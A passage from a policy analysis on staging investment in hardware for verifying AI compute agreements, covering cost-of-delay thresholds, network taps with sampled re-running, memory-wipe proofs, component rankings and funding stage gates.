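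Real signals are less reliable. Take one that is right four times out of five, whether or not the need is coming. Following it, the team would begin stage 2 in year 2 with a probability of 44%, and in some of those cases nobody would ever need the hardware. With a probability of 8% it would pause and then have to begin late. The expected cost is

20 + 180 × (0.44 + 0.08) + 0.4*d* = 113.6 + 0.4*d*

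If delay costs between $27 million and $432 million a year, following even this imperfect signal is better than either making a full start or pausing regardless of the signal. A full start is better only above that range. The delay cost that justifies a full start is therefore about four times higher for a planner with moderately good warning than for one with none. It is unclear whether any political event gives a warning that is right four times out of five. An announcement of talks probably doesn't, since the United States and China have announced several exchanges on AI without setting any limit for hardware to verify.

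### The inputs nobody knows

Engineers can roughly estimate the costs and durations of the two stages. The cost of delay is much harder to estimate and can vary a hundredfold depending on what the hardware is for.

A regulator might be able to send inspectors to data centres instead, for an extra $40 million a year. The hardware would save that amount, so *d* is about $40 million and the planner should build the prototype and pause. Two rival states that won't admit inspectors face a different calculation. If each year without verification raised the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand, *d* would be $1 billion, above every threshold in the table, including the one for 80% misfit. We have no measurement to confirm or refute that probability, and one ten times smaller would put *d* at $100 million, just below the basic threshold for a full start.

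The thresholds still make the question easier, because a planner only needs to know whether *d* is below 15, between 15 and 108, or above 108. The middle range is wide enough that quite different guesses lead to the same plan. The planner also has to decide whose losses to count. A company might count only its own lost sales, while a government would also include the risk to its citizens.

The chance of misfit is nearly as uncertain, because there are too few past cases of verification technology to estimate a rate. It is also likely to be high where delay would do the most harm. An export rule on chip location has a fairly clear text and a modest *d*. A treaty between rival powers might have an enormous *d*, but nobody has drafted it, so hardware built now is more likely to measure the wrong thing. A planner who raises *d* from 100 to 500 with a treaty in mind should therefore consider raising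 *m* too. At *d* = 500, a full start is best if misfit is 50% likely, but not if it is 80% likely.

The probability of need depends on politics, and some planners will feel that any number they choose is invented. Delaney, in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, studied an investor who doesn't know the odds and dislikes not knowing them. When this uncertainty was great enough, a lag before the project began operating reversed the uncertainty's usual effect on the decision to invest. So not knowing the odds isn't by itself a reason to wait or to hurry. A planner can try several probabilities, as in the table, and see whether the decision changes.

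### What the calculation leaves out

The example counts only money and delay. It leaves out the harm that unneeded hardware could do if an intruder took control of it or a government misused it. Suppose that building the hardware carries a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $50 million. A full start always builds the hardware, while the staged plan builds it only 40% of the time, so the full start's expected damage is 0.6 × $50 million = $30 million higher. This raises the upper threshold from $108 million to $138 million.

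That adjustment looks small because the damage is assumed to be much smaller than a catastrophe. But if rushed hardware led a government to trust a false reading, or frightened a rival into leaving the talks, the damage could be as great as any harm the programme was meant to prevent.

The calculation also assumes that building the hardware doesn't change the chance of needing it, but Ånestrand expects available hardware to make a US-China treaty more likely. Raising the chance of need in the example would not capture this benefit. The example counts only a treaty's costs, so the change would make successful hardware look more expensive. The planner has to add the value of the treaty itself.

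Suppose finished hardware raises the chance of an agreement after year 5 by five percentage points, and an agreement is worth $1 billion more than having none. This adds $50 million to the expected value of a full start and lowers the upper threshold from $108 million to $58 million. If an agreement were worth $2 billion more, the threshold would fall to $8 million, and a full start would beat staging at almost any cost of delay. The choice can therefore depend on whether finished hardware makes an agreement more likely, and the historical evidence for that is mixed.

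A prototype might produce much of the same effect. Estevez, the US export official, wanted somebody to show that location checks were workable, which doesn't require a large stock of devices. If a tested prototype is enough for negotiators to take an agreement seriously, the staged plan gets most of the benefit for a tenth of the money. But if a rival would sign only once the devices were in place, because it feared years without verification, only the full start would bring that benefit.

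Finally, the example treats every year of delay as equally harmful. In a crisis, the first few months might matter most, and hardware that arrived three years later might be nearly useless. Pausing after stage 1 would then be little better than waiting. In a slow negotiation where inspectors could do the job for a year or two, the early delay might do very little harm. A planner can replace *d* with a separate figure for each year, and should do so before paying for stage 2, because the choice between pausing and a full start depends on what happens in those three years.

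## Choosing what to build first, and when to expand or stop

The worked example treated the first stage as a single block of work. A real programme has components with very different prospects, so a funder has to judge each one before deciding which to build first.

### What most rules would have in common

Baker and colleagues argue that much of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule is. The verifier has to establish which models, data and code an operator used, and can then run the agreed tests on them. Checking compliance with either a limit on training or a duty to test models for dangerous abilities would start with that information.

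The engineering firm behind the H200 pilot gives three examples of claims that an operator might have to prove, in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*:

- A group of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones.
- The model in use is one that passed certain tests.
- A training run is following the agreed code and data.

Amodo wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most. A funder can start before they answer, by listing perhaps ten claims that plausible rules might require and counting how many each component could help check. That count is the first of four tests:

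1. How many claims could the component help check?
2. Would anyone buy it if no rule arrived?
3. How much serial time does it need?
4. How much of the work is lost if the rule changes?

Mistakes also take longer to correct when a component requires many steps that must be done in sequence. If a component takes six years and might not suit the final rule, it makes sense to start a small study early and order production late.

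### Network taps and re-running sampled work

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without changing it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that engineers can add taps at several levels of a data centre's network, and that a verifier can check the captured traffic afterwards. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a complete retrofit design based on taps. A scheme of this kind has four steps:

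1. A small trusted device at the tap computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each packet of data.
2. The operator keeps the original data and declares what work produced it.
3. The verifier picks samples at random. The operator hands over the data for those samples, and the fingerprints reveal any later change.
4. A computer with no outside connection re-runs the samples and compares the results.

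Sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier re-runs *n* random samples, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are false, a verifier that samples 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however much work the operator recorded. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

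An honest operator's results may also differ slightly from the verifier's, because AI chips introduce small numerical errors that vary from one run to the next. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a way to tell these errors from cheating by comparing the tokens, or pieces of text, that a model produced with the predictions of a trusted copy. Amodo is using DiFR in its pilot.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of the fingerprinting step on its own. A 32-core server kept up with a 400-gigabit-per-second link when packets were at least 1,500 bytes long, but fell behind with smaller ones. One of Nvidia's specialised network processors reached only about 162 gigabits per second. Putting a server beside every link would take too much space in a data centre with 10,000 links, so Amodo expects some schemes to need custom chips.

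The fingerprints also have to be long enough that two different packets are unlikely to share one. With *N* possible fingerprints, the first match comes after about √(π*N*/2) packets on average, which is 5.4 billion packets for 64-bit fingerprints. A 400-gigabit link can carry up to 595 million very small packets a second. At that rate, the first match would come after about nine seconds with 64-bit fingerprints and more than 1,200 years with 128-bit fingerprints.

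Baker and colleagues identify several weaknesses in taps and re-running. An operator might fake records of work that never happened, and detecting this requires further tests. Taps that capture all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary networking hardware, while taps further away miss much of it. A verifier also can't read encrypted traffic without the key. Baker and colleagues therefore think methods outside the chip are best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a little undeclared computing would do less harm.

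### Proof that an operator erased memory

A tap on the cables leaving a group of chips can't detect work that stays inside the group. An operator might train a secret model there and leave it in memory until the verifier stopped watching. If the operator had to erase all the memory regularly, they would lose the secret work unless they first sent it out over the tapped cables.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how a verifier could check the erasure without trusting the operator's machine. The verifier sends a starting number, and the machine fills its memory with values calculated from it. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A machine that stored the values can look them up in that time, but one that kept a secret model in that space would have to recalculate the missing values, and the verifier makes that calculation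 take longer than the time allowed.

If *q* is the number of calculation steps a cheater can complete before the deadline, and *γ* is the smallest number needed to recover a missing value, the check is secure when

*q* < *γ*

The processor in Amodo's tests could do 40,900 steps in a millisecond, and Amodo set *γ* at 65,536. A cheater with a processor more than 1.6 times as fast could therefore beat the deadline, and the verifier would have to raise *γ* and accept a slower wipe.

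Amodo first calculated that filling 130 gigabytes this way would take more than 60 hours, but dividing the memory into smaller blocks made the process much faster. Amodo scaled up measurements on H200 hardware to estimate that wiping the working memory in one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because the test drive slowed to about a twenty-fifth of its advertised speed.

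A weekly wipe would take up 0.4% of the machine's time if it lasted 43 minutes and 14% if it lasted 24 hours. Few operators would accept losing 14%, so whether the method is practical may depend on keeping disks apart from the chips, which Amodo plans to study. Amodo also had to correct its first published results, which had left out part of the security requirement, and finding that error in a blog post was much cheaper than finding it in a finished product would have been.

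### Ranking the components

The other three components are firmware attestation, tamper-evident enclosures, and integrated chips, which have the measuring circuits built in. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Component | Claims it can help check | Other buyers | Serial time | Loss if the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware attestation | Some, mainly about a chip's identity and software | Many cloud customers | Months on chips that support it | Small |
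| Network taps with re-running | Most claims about declared work | Some, including customers who want to check a rented model | 1–2 years for a pilot, longer with custom chips | Small for the method, moderate for the devices |
| Proof of erasure | Few alone, but it makes hidden work harder | Few | Months for software, longer if data centres must move disks | Small |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | None alone, but it protects evidence for nearly all | Some banks, armed forces and AI companies | 1–3 years | Moderate, because enclosures must fit particular servers |
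| Integrated chip | Nearly all, with the greatest precision | Uncertain | About 6 years until old chips provide only 10% of computing power | Very large |

Firmware attestation does best overall, but Nvidia already develops it for commercial customers, so an outside funder would add more by paying people to attack it. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's features for confidential computing and secure start-up. They also found that Nvidia had no programme for rewarding people who report flaws, and that companies with such programmes rarely paid more than $100,000. A $1 million prize would be large for the industry but would cost far less than designing a chip.

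Taps with re-running should get the largest share of an early engineering budget, because the same recorded evidence could be used under many different rules. Enclosures come next, because testing them takes time that a later programme could not recover by spending more, and a team can begin with a few cheap samples. Proof of erasure can continue as a small software project until somebody solves the disk problem.

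For now, work on integrated chips should be limited to studies, such as work on the specification and on scanning finished chips for back doors. A flaw in a circuit is usually permanent, so fixing it can mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. That is at least 1,200 times the cost of an outside design effort, which Petrie and Aarne put at $10 million to $100 million.

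The ranking depends on which rules the funder expects. A funder who expects only export controls has little use for taps inside data centres and should concentrate on attestation and location checks. For a funder preparing for a treaty without inspectors, the enclosure and the chip matter much more, although neither is likely to be ready soon.

### Flexible designs and narrow ones

A flexible device is less likely to turn out wrong for the rule, but it takes longer to build and gives attackers more to work on. Suppose a narrow device takes three years and a flexible one takes four. If the device doesn't fit the rule, the team has to start again, and the second attempt succeeds. With a development time of *T* years and a chance of misfit *m*, the expected time is

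*T*(1 + *m*)

If the flexible device has a 10% chance of misfit, it takes 4.4 years on average. The narrow device is faster on average if its own chance of misfit is below 47%. If the flexible device's complexity also led to one extra nine-month redesign, that threshold would rise to 74%.

A narrow tool therefore suits a location check for an export law whose text is clear. A narrow tool built for a treaty that nobody has drafted could easily have more than a 47% chance of not fitting the final rules, so flexibility is worth more there. Ansari similarly suggests that engineers could adapt the counters already on AI chips for domestic regulation, where operators are cooperative, and develop enclosed guarantee processors for settings that need more assurance. A single enclosed processor is easier to protect than thousands of security blocks spread across a chip, but one successful attack on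 it could defeat the whole scheme.

The tap-based design can provide flexibility with less of the added risk. Its security-critical device stays simple because it only has to make fingerprints, compare them and control what information leaves. Separate computers do the heavy work of testing the evidence, so if the rule changes, the verifier can change the tests without touching the equipment in the operator's data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* also leaves open which workloads a rule should allow.

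But a fingerprint proves only that data has not changed, so somebody must also store the data if a later rule is to make use of it. A fully used 400-gigabit link carries about 4.3 petabytes a day, far too much to keep for years. Baker and colleagues suggest logging a random sample, and one packet in 10,000 would come to about 430 gigabytes a day. A verifier would still need enough neighbouring data to re-run each piece of work, so whoever designs the sampling has to anticipate roughly what future tests will need.

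Flexible testing also risks wider monitoring. Baker and colleagues would let the operator supervise the testing computers and limit how much information leaves them. The two sides would still have to agree on new questions, but would not have to build new hardware.

### What Amodo and Lucid have under way

The published results on fingerprinting and erasure come from tests separate from Amodo's pilot, in which nobody tried to cheat. They show that the basic calculations are feasible and identify where the hardware is too slow, but the tests didn't measure how often the combined system would catch a violation. Data centres are starting to install links of 1.6 terabits a second, four times as fast as the ones Amodo tested. The fingerprinting method should still work on these links, but the devices probably won't.

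Lucid's testbed addresses the missing question about cheating. Amodo's article describes how the testbed works but doesn't include the findings of its red team, the experts paid to attack the system. A funder should read the red team's own reports before paying to expand either project.

Amodo has a stake in the field, but its measurements are useful because it publishes enough detail for others to repeat them. Both companies' opinions about how soon the field could deliver a working system deserve less weight.

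### The money so far and who could pay for more

The FlexHEG grants of November 2024 came to about $4 million. On 4 November 2026, Lucid closed a first investment round of $13 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Together, the two sums are near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range, but they fund different work. Lucid is a fifteen-person company that sells proof of where an AI model runs, which a customer might want because a contract requires its data to stay in the European Union. Investors may push Lucid towards that market even if a treaty would need something else.

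Britain has larger sums available for AI hardware, with more than £1.1 billion of public and private investment in the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). None of the programmes in the plan's summary is for verifying compliance with AI rules. The closest is an £18 million research programme on hardware security, which covers areas such as protecting memory. A team developing secure key storage might qualify. Another £120 million supports new AI hardware, including at least £20 million for the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies test new systems on realistic work. ARIA, which commissioned the FlexHEG report, had already put £50 million into the lab.

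The plan could help indirectly. It includes a £750 million public supercomputer, £400 million of which will be spent on specialised chips. If the government required suppliers to support attestation and leave room for network taps, it would gain a large test site without buying a separate data centre. As the owner, it could also let a red team attack the equipment without negotiating access to a company's secrets. The plan also funds training, including £12 million for doctoral students in chip design, which could eventually ease the shortage of engineers.

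Different funders suit different stages. Philanthropists can pay for early tests that will never earn revenue, and for attacks that manufacturers might prefer to avoid. Baker and colleagues also suggest that DARPA and governments' AI safety institutes could fund research, and that NIST, the US standards agency, could run a contest to break new designs.

Chipmakers would have to do much of the work on an integrated chip, so they would need a reason to assign engineers to it and perhaps accept lower performance. CNAS's idea of promising access to export markets might provide one. But a later administration could close those markets again, so a chipmaker might reasonably ask for a binding licence before redesigning a product.

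### Pilots, attack tests, then manufacture

Baker and colleagues expect investment, pilot programmes and red teaming to drive progress. A programme should normally run pilots first, so that red teams have a working system to attack, and then begin manufacture once the attack tests are over. The stages can overlap, since a team can attack a sample enclosure in the first year, long before the network equipment is ready.

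A programme can stop developing one piece of hardware without leaving an agreement entirely unchecked if other forms of verification are in place. Three of the six forms that Baker and colleagues describe rely mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Governments could begin these at short notice.

### A specimen set of stage gates

A stage gate is useful only if the funder sets its conditions before seeing the results. The gates below follow the four-year retrofit schedule, and the figures are illustrative.

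| Gate | Expand if | Redirect if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6: claims | Two independent users, such as a regulator and an AI developer, name in writing claims for which they would accept this evidence | They want only location checks, so the money moves to firmware | Nobody has named a claim by month 12 |
| Month 15: components | The tap misses no packets in 24 hours at the pilot site's full link speed, and weekly wipes take under 1% of machine time | One component fails and the design can work without it | Both fail again after one redesign |
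| Month 24: combined prototype | It catches 59 of 59 planted violations and slows normal work by under 2% | It misses only one kind of violation, which inspectors could check | After six more months it still misses over a quarter, or slows work by over 10% |
| Month 33: attack tests | An outside team with the full plans and $1 million can't falsify the record without leaving visible marks | The team finds a flaw with a known repair, which earns one nine-month redesign | The redesign also fails |
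| After month 33: production | An adopted rule or signed order requires this evidence, or the estimated cost of delay passes the threshold for a full start | The rule needs a different measurement, so the team reuses the tested parts in a new design | Three years pass without a rule, an order or a serious draft |

By Amodo's estimates, weekly wipes would pass the second gate if they covered only working memory, but would fail it if they also covered the disks. If they failed, the team would have to redesign the storage or drop the wipes and accept a weaker guarantee.

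The test needs 59 trials because a system that caught only 95% of violations would have just under a 5% chance (0.95^59) of catching 59 in a row. A perfect score on 59 independent trials is therefore good evidence that the true rate is above 95%. A perfect score on 20 trials would support only a rate above about 86%. Either result covers only the kinds of cheating the testers thought to plant, so the programme also needs attackers who can invent their own.

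The $1 million attack test is also limited, because a state could spend far more. Passing it supports using the device where inspectors visit, but would not be enough for a treaty that relied on the hardware alone. A funder preparing for such a treaty should set a larger attack budget at the start, because raising the standard after the team has passed would look arbitrary and might drive good engineers away.

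Someone outside the project team should decide whether the project has passed. If a condition turns out to be badly chosen, the funder can change it for the next test and publish the reason, but should still record the original result.

### Signs that only inertia is keeping a programme alive

Programmes rarely stop on their own, because the people who know most about them usually have jobs that depend on them. A reviewer should look for changes such as these:

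- The team relaxes a condition after failing it.
- Progress reports count meetings and papers, and the last attack test was more than a year ago.
- The users who named claims at the first gate have left or will no longer put their interest in writing.
- The prototype still runs on a generation of chips that data centres have stopped buying.
- A chipmaker now sells the same function, and outsiders have tested it.
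- The main argument for continuing is the money already spent.

Past spending can't be recovered, so the funder should compare only the remaining cost with the remaining benefit. But if a project always seems to be $5 million from completion, each new grant may look worthwhile even though the project never finishes. Suppose a team spends $5 million between two reviews and its estimate of the remaining cost doesn't fall. The funder might accept this once if the team had learned something important, but should stop if it happens again at the next review, unless an outside reviewer can explain the delay.

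If the funder stops the programme, it can preserve some of the work for a small part of the annual budget by paying the team to publish its designs and failed tests, keep samples for later attack tests, and train another group in the methods. If the programme stopped because there was no rule, two or three engineers could keep the test equipment working and follow changes in AI chips. The funder should set an end date for that arrangement as well.
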